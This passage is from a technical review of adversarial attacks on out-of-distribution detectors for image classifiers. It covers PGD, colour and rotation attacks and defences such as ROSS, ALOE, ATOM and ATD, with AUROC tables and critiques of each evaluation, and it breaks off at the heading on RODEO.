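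Fort took 128 CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs and moved their pixels along the sign of the score's gradient for 30 small steps. At a radius of 1/255, AUROC fell to 41.33%. With plain confidence as the score, AUROC fell from 94.28% to 27.48%.

The relative Mahalanobis score was more robust, falling from 97.11% to 71.84%. It is the distance to the nearest class average minus the distance to the average of all the training data, which removes whatever makes an input unusual for every class. Averaging the scores of two transformers also helped. In a separate test at a slightly lower resolution, their relative Mahalanobis scores had AUROCs of 69.82% and 68.53% under attack, while the average of the two scores had an AUROC of 78.64%. The attack followed the gradient of the averaged score, so it targeted both models. On house numbers, which are far-OOD and easier to detect without an attack, the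 relative score's advantage was smaller, at 43.22% against 34.47%.

These results depend heavily on which version of the image the attacker can change. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels and are enlarged to 384 × 384 for the transformer. Fort's main attack changes the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many pixel values and can hold patterns too fine for the small one. When the attack had to change the original image, the Mahalanobis AUROC at 1/255 fell only to 93.11%. Which figure applies depends on whether a real system would accept the enlarged image as input. The 93.11% comes from only 32 images and a fairly simple attack, so it does not prove that small images are safe.

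Fort also attacked a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers). CLIP needs no training on the ID classes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) describes the basic method, in which the user writes a short text for each ID class. The detector measures how similar the image is to each text, applies a softmax to the similarities and uses the largest value as its score. Fort used a variant that also needs names for the OOD classes. Its score is the image's best match among the ID class names minus its best match among the OOD class names. An attack at 1/255 reduced this variant's AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%, the worst result in the study.

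Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, later found such detectors resilient to common image noise but highly sensitive to the wording of the texts. This resilience does not contradict the earlier finding, because the noise was not optimised against the detector. The sensitivity to wording is mainly a problem for whoever sets up the detector, since an attacker who can only submit images cannot change the texts.

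An attacker can also target the features instead of the score. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes such an attack on a very large CLIP model. The attack picks a random ID training image and changes an OOD image until the two have similar features. The researchers then remove the chosen training image from the detector's reference set, so the altered image has to resemble the remaining ones to pass. A close enough match affects every score computed from those features, whether it uses nearest neighbours, class averages or matching texts, so switching between these scores would not be a defence. In this experiment, the changes were visible along the edges of the patches into which the transformer divides the image, and the researchers also made a smoothed version of the attack.

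### Rotations and colour changes

All the attacks on detectors so far add a fine pattern to the pixels. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary image editing can also fool a detector. The attacker adjusts either five parameters that rotate, shift, scale and shear the image, or four that set its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A CIFAR-10 detector should still reject a picture of a house number after these edits, because it still shows a house number.

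The search needs only the detector's score for each image it tries. It makes a random change to the parameters and keeps the change if the score moves towards in-distribution (ID). Sometimes it also keeps a change that moves the score away from ID, which helps it escape local optima. After 2,000 steps it returns the most ID-like image it found.

Yoon and colleagues applied the search to 5,000 house-number images. For comparison, they ran a black-box attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.01. The AUROC values, in per cent, are for detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

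| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector is the only post-hoc detector in this table. Changing four colour settings reduced its performance more than a black-box attack that could adjust thousands of pixel values separately, although a gradient attack on the pixels would have been stronger than the black-box one. The detector was especially likely to accept pink and cyan images. On photographs of faces, colour changes cut its AUROC from 79.6% to 6.4%.

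The trained defences also had weaknesses here, and each was strongest against the kind of change its training had included. ACET and GOOD both train against small pixel changes, and both lost more performance to rotation and scaling than to the pixel attack. Even a slight rotation changes many pixel values by far more than 0.01, which takes the image outside the region their training covers. CSI withstood rotation and scaling well but not the pixel attack. Its training compares transformed copies of images, probably including changes much like those in the search.

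An image that fools one detector may also fool another. Yoon and colleagues found that this happened most often between detectors of similar design, such as ACET and outlier exposure, and rarely between outlier exposure and CSI. The Mahalanobis detector was also vulnerable to images optimised against other detectors.

### Recent scores, attacked in both directions

Newer post-hoc scores remain vulnerable. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, used 40 steps of PGD to attack both familiar scores and two newer ones, GEN and fDBD. One attack raises the scores of OOD images, and a separate one lowers the scores of ID images. GEN is a generalised form of entropy computed from the class probabilities. fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, on the principle that OOD inputs tend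 to be closer to them.

They also tested PRO, a 2025 method that can be added to an existing score. PRO changes the input in several small steps to lower its score, then uses the lowered score. This helps on ordinary data because OOD scores tend to fall further than ID scores. ODIN instead takes a step that raises the score, and relies on ID scores rising further than OOD scores.

The table gives average AUROC, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The last four rows are for ROSS, the repair that Stoica and colleagues propose.

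| Detector | Raising OOD scores, 2/255 | Raising OOD scores, 4/255 | Raising OOD scores, 8/255 | Lowering ID scores, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 | 27.89 |
| Energy | 55.20 | 22.85 | 3.24 | 20.79 |
| GEN | 56.93 | 24.07 | 3.51 | 26.04 |
| ODIN | 52.57 | 25.85 | 5.62 | 24.81 |
| fDBD | 69.51 | 43.52 | 17.86 | 35.54 |
| PRO with GEN | 73.01 | 41.28 | 10.54 | 55.99 |
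| PRO with fDBD | 74.88 | 47.59 | 19.62 | 54.11 |
| ROSS with confidence | 77.65 | 69.98 | 52.65 | 52.29 |
| ROSS with energy | 80.57 | 69.96 | 51.17 | 56.99 |
| ROSS with GEN | 78.78 | 71.62 | 54.32 | 56.85 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.02 | 74.58 | 58.81 | 59.10 |

Raising the OOD scores at 8/255 left none of the first seven detectors with an AUROC above 20%, and even the best had an FPR95 above 99%. At smaller radii, the scores look less fragile than in the tests of Chen and colleagues. For confidence at 2/255, Stoica and colleagues measured an AUROC of 57.81%, while Chen and colleagues measured 1.2%. The gap does not show that confidence has become more robust, because Chen and colleagues changed the scores of both in-distribution and OOD inputs and used a different network and attack objective.

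PRO helps much more against the attack that lowers ID scores than against the one that raises OOD scores. At 8/255, adding it to GEN raised AUROC by 30 points against the first attack but by only 7 against the second. A likely reason is that an attacked image has little room left to move in the direction of the attack. When an attacker has already lowered an ID image's score as far as possible, PRO's own steps can lower it only a little further, but they still lower the scores of the untouched OOD images, which restores part of the gap. When the attacker has raised the OOD scores, PRO has to undo the attack with small steps that also lower the scores of the untouched ID images.

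PRO can make detection worse. For CIFAR-100 classifiers at 4/255, it raised fDBD's AUROC from 32.94% to 38.82% against the score-lowering attack but reduced it from 30.40% to 28.38% against the score-raising one.

By the same reasoning, ODIN should do better when the attacker raises OOD scores, because its upward step then mostly helps the unattacked ID images. In the same CIFAR-100 test, its AUROC was 31.36% against the score-raising attack and 27.76% against the score-lowering one. (The paper's discussion swaps these two figures, but its table agrees with the explanation.) Plain confidence had 21.83% and 32.40%, so ODIN did better than it against the first attack and worse against the second. ODIN also changes the temperature, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the upward step.

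### ROSS: scoring noisy copies

ROSS replaces the deliberate step with random ones. It works with any existing score and leaves the classifier unchanged:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the existing score for every copy and take the median, S_med.
3. Measure how far each copy's score lies from S_med, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation, σ_med, which is large if the score is unstable.
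4. Compare S_med with a threshold, S_95, which 95% of held-out ID images exceed. If S_med is no higher than S_95, it is the final score.
5. If S_med is higher, multiply the excess by a stability bonus. The final score is S_95 + (S_med − S_95)(1 + λ/σ_med), with λ = 0.05.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S_95 is 0.6 and two images have a median score of 0.8, which exceeds S_95 by 0.2. If the first image has a deviation of 0.01, its excess is multiplied by 6 and its final score is 1.8. If the second has a deviation of 0.1, its excess is multiplied by 1.5 and its final score is 0.9. The larger increase for stable scores is based on the idea that a classifier's output varies more erratically around unfamiliar images than around familiar ones. Stoica and colleagues apply the increase only to scores above S_95 because some far-OOD images have very stable but low scores.

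The noise disrupts the attack because it is much larger than the attacker's changes. Its standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the attacker's limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Noise this large may break a pattern that depends on thousands of small, coordinated changes, and the few copies on which the pattern still works have little effect on the median.

Under the score-raising attack at 8/255, the four scores had AUROCs of 3.24% to 17.86% without ROSS and 51.17% to 58.81% with it. ROSS was about equally resistant to attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it. But an AUROC in the fifties is close to chance, and at the 95% threshold ROSS still accepted between 82% and 94% of the attacked images. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC at this radius was below chance, at 37.54% to 44.72%. It was more useful at 2/255, where its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 78% to 81%.

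The noise also makes ordinary detection worse. These AUROC values, in per cent, are for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, and the attack raises OOD scores:

| Noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 77.65 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 79.34 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.78 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.71 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues describe the loss at their chosen noise level of 0.1 as minimal. Compared with noise of 0.025, however, AUROC on unattacked images falls by 6.4 points and FPR95 rises from 32% to 46%. Noise of 0.05 lowers AUROC on these images by only 1.6 points and still more than doubles the AUROC under attack at 8/255. At 0.25, the noise hides so much of the image that the detector performs poorly with or without an attack. Computing time is less of a problem because the 25 copies can run in parallel. The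 time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

Stoica and colleagues did not report attacks on the median alone, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from the stability bonus. The bonus changes only the ranking of images above S_95 and cannot move an image across that point, so a detector with its threshold exactly there would accept the same images if it used the median alone. On unattacked CIFAR-10 data, the bonus raised the average AUROC with GEN from 83.73% to 84.72%.

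### How hard the test of ROSS was

The main attack on ROSS follows the gradient of the underlying score at a single, noise-free image and ignores the 25 noisy copies that ROSS uses. The researchers then check whether the resulting image also fools ROSS. An adaptive attack would instead look for images whose scores stay high after noise is added. It would usually do this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise before each step.

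Stoica and colleagues tried an attack that averages over five noisy copies of the input, with a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. It was weaker than the main attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that this is expected because the underlying score gives a precise direction, while an average over noisy copies gives an erratic one, and they cite earlier research that found no advantage from averaging until the noise reaches about 0.5. They add that ROSS does not hide its gradients, and that black-box attacks could not reliably defeat it at radii up to 8/255.

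The argument explains why an attack with few samples might fail, but it does not show that the main attack is close to the strongest possible. An attacker who knows about ROSS can start from the image the main attack found and improve on it, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as well. This one did worse, which suggests that its search was poor. Five copies give a rough estimate of the gradient, and taking the median makes it rougher, because the gradient of the median of an odd number of copies depends only on the middle copy.

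A fuller test would average over many more copies at each step, increasing the number until the results stopped changing. It could replace the median with a smooth approximation during the search, then measure success with the real median and fresh noise. It would start from several points, including the results of the main attack, and cover 8/255, CIFAR-100 and both directions. It should also target the stability bonus by searching for images whose scores are both high and steady, because ROSS rewards that combination. The radius should grow until the attack succeeds almost every time, because an attack that fails even without a meaningful limit is broken. Until someone runs such a test, the 51% to 59% at 8/255 is only an upper limit on worst-case performance. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a light first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may require retraining, as in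 ALOE, Chen and colleagues' defence.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), another recent post-hoc detector, has been tested even less directly. It combines three signals: a version of the energy score, an estimate of how easily a small change in the features would alter the prediction, and the stability of the prediction when the image is flipped or cropped. In the paper's tests on four ImageNet classifiers, it had a higher average AUROC than any of 15 other post-hoc detectors. But the attacks in those tests altered ID images to fool the classifier, and none was designed to keep TriScore from detecting the altered images. An attacker would have to manipulate all three signals at once, which may be harder than manipulating one, but all three come from the same network and an attack can follow the gradient of their combination.

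## ALOE and ATOM: training on perturbed outliers, and how it fared when re-tested

In adversarial outlier exposure, an attack searches near each outlier for the image that maximises the classifier's loss, and training then minimises the loss on that image, which makes this a min-max problem. ACET originally used noise as the outliers, while ALOE and ATOM, two methods from one research group, use photographs. Both ALOE and ATOM had high AUROCs under attack in their original tests, but ATOM lost most of its robustness when another group attacked it differently.

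### ALOE

Chen and colleagues designed ALOE for attackers who may alter both ID and OOD images. It minimises

E[ max −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ E[ max −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z + δ) ].

Here x is a training image with correct class y, z is an outlier and p_k is the probability of class k. Each maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε that leave a valid image. The term for x is the ordinary adversarial training loss, and the term for z is the highest outlier-exposure loss that any allowed change to z can produce. With ten classes, the outlier-exposure loss is 2.30 when all are equally probable and 4.15 when one class has probability 91% and the other nine have 1% each.

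PGD approximates both maxima during training. At the main radius of 1/255, it takes only two steps of 1/255 from a random starting point. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, λ was 0.5 and the network was a DenseNet.

The test attack changed ID and OOD images by up to 1/255. These are average AUROC values, in per cent, over six OOD sets:

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
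|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
| Perturbed ID images, no outliers | 87.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
| Perturbed ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

Perturbing the ID images alone, without any outliers, produced much of the gain. Perturbing the outliers as well added 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. The FPR95 under attack was still 54% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100, so the detector made many mistakes at a working threshold. ALOE barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 (93.9%, against 94.1% for a standard classifier) but reduced it by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100.

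A change of 1/255 is very small. On CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC fell to 83.3% at 2/255 and 73.5% at 3/255, then rose to 75.5% at 4/255. A fixed network's worst-case AUROC cannot rise when larger changes are allowed, so either the researchers trained a separate network for each limit or the ten-step attack missed some of the worst images.

### ATOM and outlier mining

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, dropped the perturbed ID images and changed how the network rejects an input. An ATOM network has K + 1 outputs, and the extra one is a class for outliers. The loss is

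E[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ E[ max −log p_{K+1}(z′) ], where the maximum runs over all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε.

The detector rejects an input if p_{K+1} reaches a threshold, so 1 − p_{K+1} serves as the detection score. Training used five PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and perturbed only half of each batch of outliers to keep performance on unperturbed ones.

The other new element is the choice of outliers. Without it, the researchers found, the network soon put nearly all the outliers firmly in the extra class, and further training on such easy images hardly moved the boundary between ID and OOD. ATOM therefore chooses new outliers before each pass through the training data:

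1. Draw N = 400,000 images at random from the outlier collection.
2. Compute p_{K+1} for each of them with the current network, without an attack.
3. Sort the images from the lowest value (hardest to reject) to the highest.
4. Skip the first qN images and train on the next 100,000.

For CIFAR-10, q was 0.125, so ATOM skipped the 50,000 hardest images and used the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, q was 0.5, so it skipped 200,000. ATOM skips the hardest images because Tiny Images still contains pictures of the CIFAR classes even after the CIFAR images themselves are removed, and a network that learns to reject those pictures gets worse. With another outlier collection that had far fewer such pictures, q = 0 worked best.

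Chen and colleagues also analysed mining in a simplified model. The ID data follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball whose centre it must estimate. Estimating the centre from ID data alone takes on the order of d/γ² examples, where γ sets the margin between ID and OOD data. Mined outliers reduce this to d/γ⁴. Outliers far from the boundary don't help, because a good and a bad centre both reject them, and mislabelled ID images count against the good one. However, the number of outliers that the general proof requires grows exponentially with γ⁴, though far fewer suffice if they lie evenly around the boundary.

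The test attack changed only OOD images, by up to 8/255, in 40 steps of 1/255. The researchers also trained their own version of ACET on photographs from the same outlier collection. These are average AUROC values, in per cent, over six OOD sets:

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 0.3 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
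| ACET on photographs | 97.7 | 78.1 | 89.3 | 59.5 |
| ATOM without perturbed outliers | 99.3 | 1.2 | 92.6 | 0.8 |
| ATOM without mining | 99.1 | 68.6 | 89.6 | 58.8 |
| ATOM | 99.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

ATOM's FPR95 under attack was 21% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on CIFAR-100, and its classification accuracy was about the same as a standard classifier's. Mining alone gave no protection, but combining it with training on perturbed outliers improved results by 20 to 29 points over that training alone. Using the hardest outliers (q = 0) gave less resistance to the attack than using easier ones (q = 0.5), with AUROCs under attack of 73.1% and 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

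A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five restarts, lowered ATOM's AUROC to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on CIFAR-100. The standard attack had therefore missed some of the perturbed images that best fool the detector.

### When the gradient is exactly zero

Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why detectors of this type are hard to test. A ReLU unit that is off has a slope of zero, so if every unit in some layer is off, small changes to the input don't affect anything after that layer, and the gradient of the score is exactly zero. This is unlikely throughout the ball around an ID image, because the network can't tell the classes apart without active units. It is more likely around an outlier, where training rewards a constant output.

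PGD therefore stalls on a flat region no matter how many steps it takes. The tester cannot tell from the low score whether the flat region fills the whole ball, which would mean real robustness, or ends a short distance away.

ATOM's original results contain signs of this. For the CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as the OOD data, an attack that could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 left AUROC at 93.68% and FPR95 at 37.78%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with Places365 scenes, the attack lowered AUROC only from 97.92% to 97.78%. The attack did work on two of the six OOD sets, where it lowered AUROC from above 99% to about 70%.

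### A stronger set of attacks

Meinke and colleagues re-tested ATOM and ACET as competitors for ProoD, their own defence with proven confidence limits. (ACET also came from Hein's group, so the re-test was not only of other people's work.) They ran several attacks on each OOD image and kept the highest score that any of them found:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five random restarts.
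- PGD with 200 steps and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Its first step size is 0.1. If a step fails to raise the score, the attack goes back and halves the step size. If the step succeeds, the next one is 10% larger.
- The black-box SquareAttack, with 5,000 queries.

The 200-step attack ran from seven starting points. One was a decontrasted version of the image, with every pixel value moved as far towards mid-grey as the ball allows. Three were random points in the ball, and the other three were the original image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001, which is far too small to see.

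The initial noise is tiny because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found on MNIST that a large random change at the start often moved the image onto a flat region, while a start close to the original was more likely to have a usable gradient. Going back after a failed step helps because a step that is too long can also end on a flat region.

All the attacks raised the final detection score directly, as the original attack on ATOM had. The original attack on ACET instead maximised the outlier-exposure loss, which can rise without much increase in confidence. If one of ten classes has a probability of one in ten billion and the other nine are equally likely, the loss is 4.28, higher than the 4.15 in the earlier example, but the confidence is 11% instead of 91%. An attack on this loss can therefore end with an image that the detector still rejects.

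### Results of the re-test

Meinke and colleagues tested two versions of each method. For the first, they retrained ATOM and ACET with the original code but used a ResNet-18 network, a radius of 0.01, and OpenImages photographs as outliers in place of 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn over offensive labels. For the second, they attacked the trained DenseNets that the ATOM researchers had released. The table gives accuracy and adversarial AUROC at a radius of 0.01, in per cent. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and the reverse.

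| Classifier | Model | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, retrained | 93.6 | 21.7 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, released | 95.2 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET, retrained | 93.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET, released | 91.5 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, retrained | 68.3 | 50.3 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
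| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, released | 75.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET, retrained | 73.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET, released | 74.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The released models are the fairest check on the original results because their training was unchanged. On images of house numbers, which both tests used, the CIFAR-100 ATOM model had an AUROC of 93.68% under the original attack and 0.2% under the new ones, even though the new attacks could change each pixel value by only about a third as much. Every image the new attacks found was also within the original attack's limit of 8/255, so the original figure greatly overestimated worst-case performance at that limit.

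The released ACET model for CIFAR-10 is an exception, with AUROCs between 80.5% and 98.3%. Meinke and colleagues write in the main text that the released models did even worse than the retrained ones, but their appendix contradicts this for ACET on CIFAR-10. There they describe robustness as almost non-existent only for the two ATOM models and the CIFAR-100 ACET model, which matches the appendix table.

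ATOM also retained some robustness after retraining. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC stayed between 50.3% and 80.7%, while outlier exposure had at most 0.7%. Its accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for a standard classifier. It was also of little use at the 95% threshold, where it accepted 86% to 99.6% of the attacked images.

Both robust models in the table have the lowest accuracy for their dataset. The other models may have reached high accuracy by not learning to detect perturbed outliers, but two cases are too few to establish this.

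Robustness also varied greatly between OOD sets. The retrained CIFAR-10 ATOM model had an adversarial AUROC of 98.4% on scenes shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels but 12.1% on small crops from the same collection of scenes. On held-out images from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers, its adversarial AUROC was 22.3%. The average over several OOD sets can therefore be fairly high even when the detector fails on some of them.

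### Why the results for ACET disagree

Bitterwolf and colleagues had trained ACET on photographs two years before the re-test was published, and their CIFAR-10 model was robust too. The three CIFAR-10 versions differ in several ways. The last two rows give adversarial AUROC, in per cent, at a radius of 0.01:

| | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Released with ATOM | Retrained by Meinke and colleagues |
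|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Plain convolutional network | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
| Outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 80 Million Tiny Images | OpenImages |
| Training radius | 0.01 | 8/255 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 89.3 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 74.5 | 80.5 | 4.0 |
| House numbers | 88.0 | 87.6 | 4.6 |

A stronger attack in the re-test cannot be the whole explanation, because Meinke and colleagues used the same attacks on the released model, which held up, and on the retrained one, which did not. The attack on the earliest model was not weak, since it used Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts and also tried images that had fooled other models.

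The choice of outliers is a more plausible cause. Both robust versions used Tiny Images, the collection that the CIFAR datasets were drawn from, so its images are probably closer to the boundary the detector has to learn. When the ATOM researchers replaced Tiny Images with crops from ImageNet, ACET's AUROC under attack rose from 78% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 59% to 91% on CIFAR-100. Those figures come from the weaker attack, so they may partly reflect how often that attack stalled.

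However, training on Tiny Images did not make the released CIFAR-100 ACET model robust, even though it has the same network design and training recipe as the robust CIFAR-10 model. The retrained CIFAR-10 model had an adversarial AUROC of 5.6% even on held-out OpenImages pictures, so an unfamiliar image source does not fully explain its failure.

The network and the attack used in training could also matter. Bitterwolf and colleagues' plain convolutional network has no normalisation layers, which may change where its output becomes flat. Their training attack took 40 small steps from the outlier itself, while ATOM's took five larger steps from a random point. A short attack is more likely to miss the worst images, but five steps were evidently enough for the released CIFAR-10 model.

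Chance may also have contributed. The ATOM researchers ran each experiment once, and Meinke and colleagues found that training ATOM or ACET sometimes produced almost no robustness. Meinke and colleagues repeated training for their own method but not for these two. No experiment changed one factor at a time over several runs, so it is unclear from the papers which difference mattered. The high figures for ACET are only upper limits, and Meinke and colleagues think a better attack might well lower them.

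### ALOE after the re-test

Meinke and colleagues did not test ALOE, so their results are not direct evidence against it. ALOE's original evaluation has some of the same weaknesses, including a short attack on a proxy for the score. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) also notes that ALOE's radius of 1/255 was small.

ALOE might hold up better than ATOM because it also trains on perturbed ID images. Meinke and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was adversarially trained on ID images but had no outlier exposure. At a radius of 0.01, its adversarial AUROC was 75.3% against CIFAR-100 and 84.0% against house numbers, far above those of the retrained ATOM and ACET models. Its accuracy was 87.4%, about 8 points below a standard classifier's.

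Perturbed ID images matter even more if the attacker can alter ID inputs at test time. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) notes that ATOM has no protection against such attacks. In a later comparison, *HALO* (2025) reports that ATOM failed when the attack changed ID images, while ALOE remained reasonably robust.

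## Later trained defences: ATD, RODEO and AROS

ALOE was tested against changes of 1/255, and ATOM was tested only against attacks on OOD images. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 to both ID and OOD images, and every earlier detector they tested did worse than chance. Three later defences, ATD, RODEO and AROS, have all been evaluated with this harder test. AROS has the best results, with an AUROC of about 80% under attack on CIFAR-10, but gradient masking may account for part of that figure.

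### Attacking both sides at 8/255

The 2022 attack was end-to-end, meaning it followed the gradient of the final detection score. The original evaluation of OSAD, which adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained classifier, had attacked only the classifier. On CIFAR-10, attacking the classifier left OSAD's AUROC at 81.3%, while an equally large attack on the detection score reduced it to 54.4%.

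Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the defences at a radius of 8/255 and averaged the results over eight OOD sets, including handwritten digits, scenes, birds and flowers. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data in every column except the last. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits, and HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy than the usual kind.

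| Detector | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN, on features | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 | 8.8 |
| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 | 10.8 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 26.3 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 | 12.3 |
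| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 | 12.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 | 55.3 |

Most of the earlier detectors were tested with only ten PGD steps from a single starting point, while ATOM and ATD were tested with 100 steps. A stronger attack could only have lowered the earlier detectors' figures further, so the finding that they fail would still hold. The best of them was HAT, which is trained without outliers and reached 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and, using the Mahalanobis score, 36.3% on CIFAR-100.

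Training ALOE on perturbed outliers made almost no difference at this radius. With confidence as the score and both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 28.7% for ALOE and 28.5% for a version trained on unaltered outliers. In the ALOE paper's tests at a radius of 1/255, perturbing the outliers had added 13 points.

An attack on both sides is harsher because AUROC depends on the gap between ID and OOD scores, and the attacker can now close it from both ends. The worst-case AUROC becomes

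P( min s(x′) > max s(z′) ),

where x′ and z′ range over the balls around a random ID image and a random OOD image. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scores of each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that ID scores are 3 points higher on average. The AUROC is then 98%. If a change of 8/255 can move any score by 2 points, an attack on one side narrows the gap to 1 point and leaves an AUROC of 76%. An attack on both sides reverses the gap, and AUROC falls to 24%.

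The radius matters just as much. If scores shift in proportion to the size of the perturbation, a perturbation of 1/255 moves each score by only 0.25 points, and this detector still has an AUROC of 96% under a two-sided attack. The same detector can therefore have an almost perfect AUROC in one paper and one worse than chance in another.

A two-sided figure also doesn't show which kind of error the attacker caused. ATOM's AUROC was 44.7% when the attack changed only OOD images and 15.6% when it changed only ID images, which ATOM's training had never perturbed.

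### ATD: outliers from a generator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that any fixed collection of outlier images covers only a small part of the inputs a detector may receive. Their defence, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), therefore adds generated outliers. It builds on OpenGAN, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial outliers, and a discriminator learns to separate them from ID data. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce outliers that are harder to reject.

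ATD differs from OpenGAN in using a robust feature extractor f, which is a HAT classifier without its last layer. The generator G produces artificial features instead of whole images, because features have far fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. The discriminator's output D, which is close to 1 for ID inputs, serves as the detection score. The discriminator maximises the following objective while the generator minimises it:

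E[ min log D(f(x′)) ] + α E[ min log(1 − D(f(z′))) ] + (1 − α) E[ log(1 − D(G(n))) ].

The first term covers ID images, and the second covers real outliers, which here are photographs of food. In both terms, PGD searches for the change within the ball that most misleads the discriminator. The third term covers features that the generator makes from random numbers n. The weight α is 0.5.

ATD does not perturb the generated outliers, because the generator is already trained to make outliers that fool the discriminator. In a version of ATD that generated images instead of features, perturbing the outliers lowered the two-sided AUROC from 56.0% to 54.6%. The researchers suspect that the generated outliers change too much during training for perturbing them to help.

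With both ID and OOD inputs attacked, ATD's AUROC was 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on CIFAR-100. Much of this robustness comes from the extractor, because a discriminator can hardly separate ID from OOD features if the attacker can move those features almost anywhere. On CIFAR-10, ATD still reached 51.1% with a robust extractor and a discriminator trained without perturbed images, but only 2.9% with an ordinary extractor and an adversarially trained discriminator.

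Attacks transferred from other detectors lowered ATD's two-sided AUROC much less than the direct attack did, leaving it at 86.5% or higher. This is expected if ATD's gradients are informative, but the test is weak because the transferred attacks took only a single step.

### RODEO: outliers close to the training data

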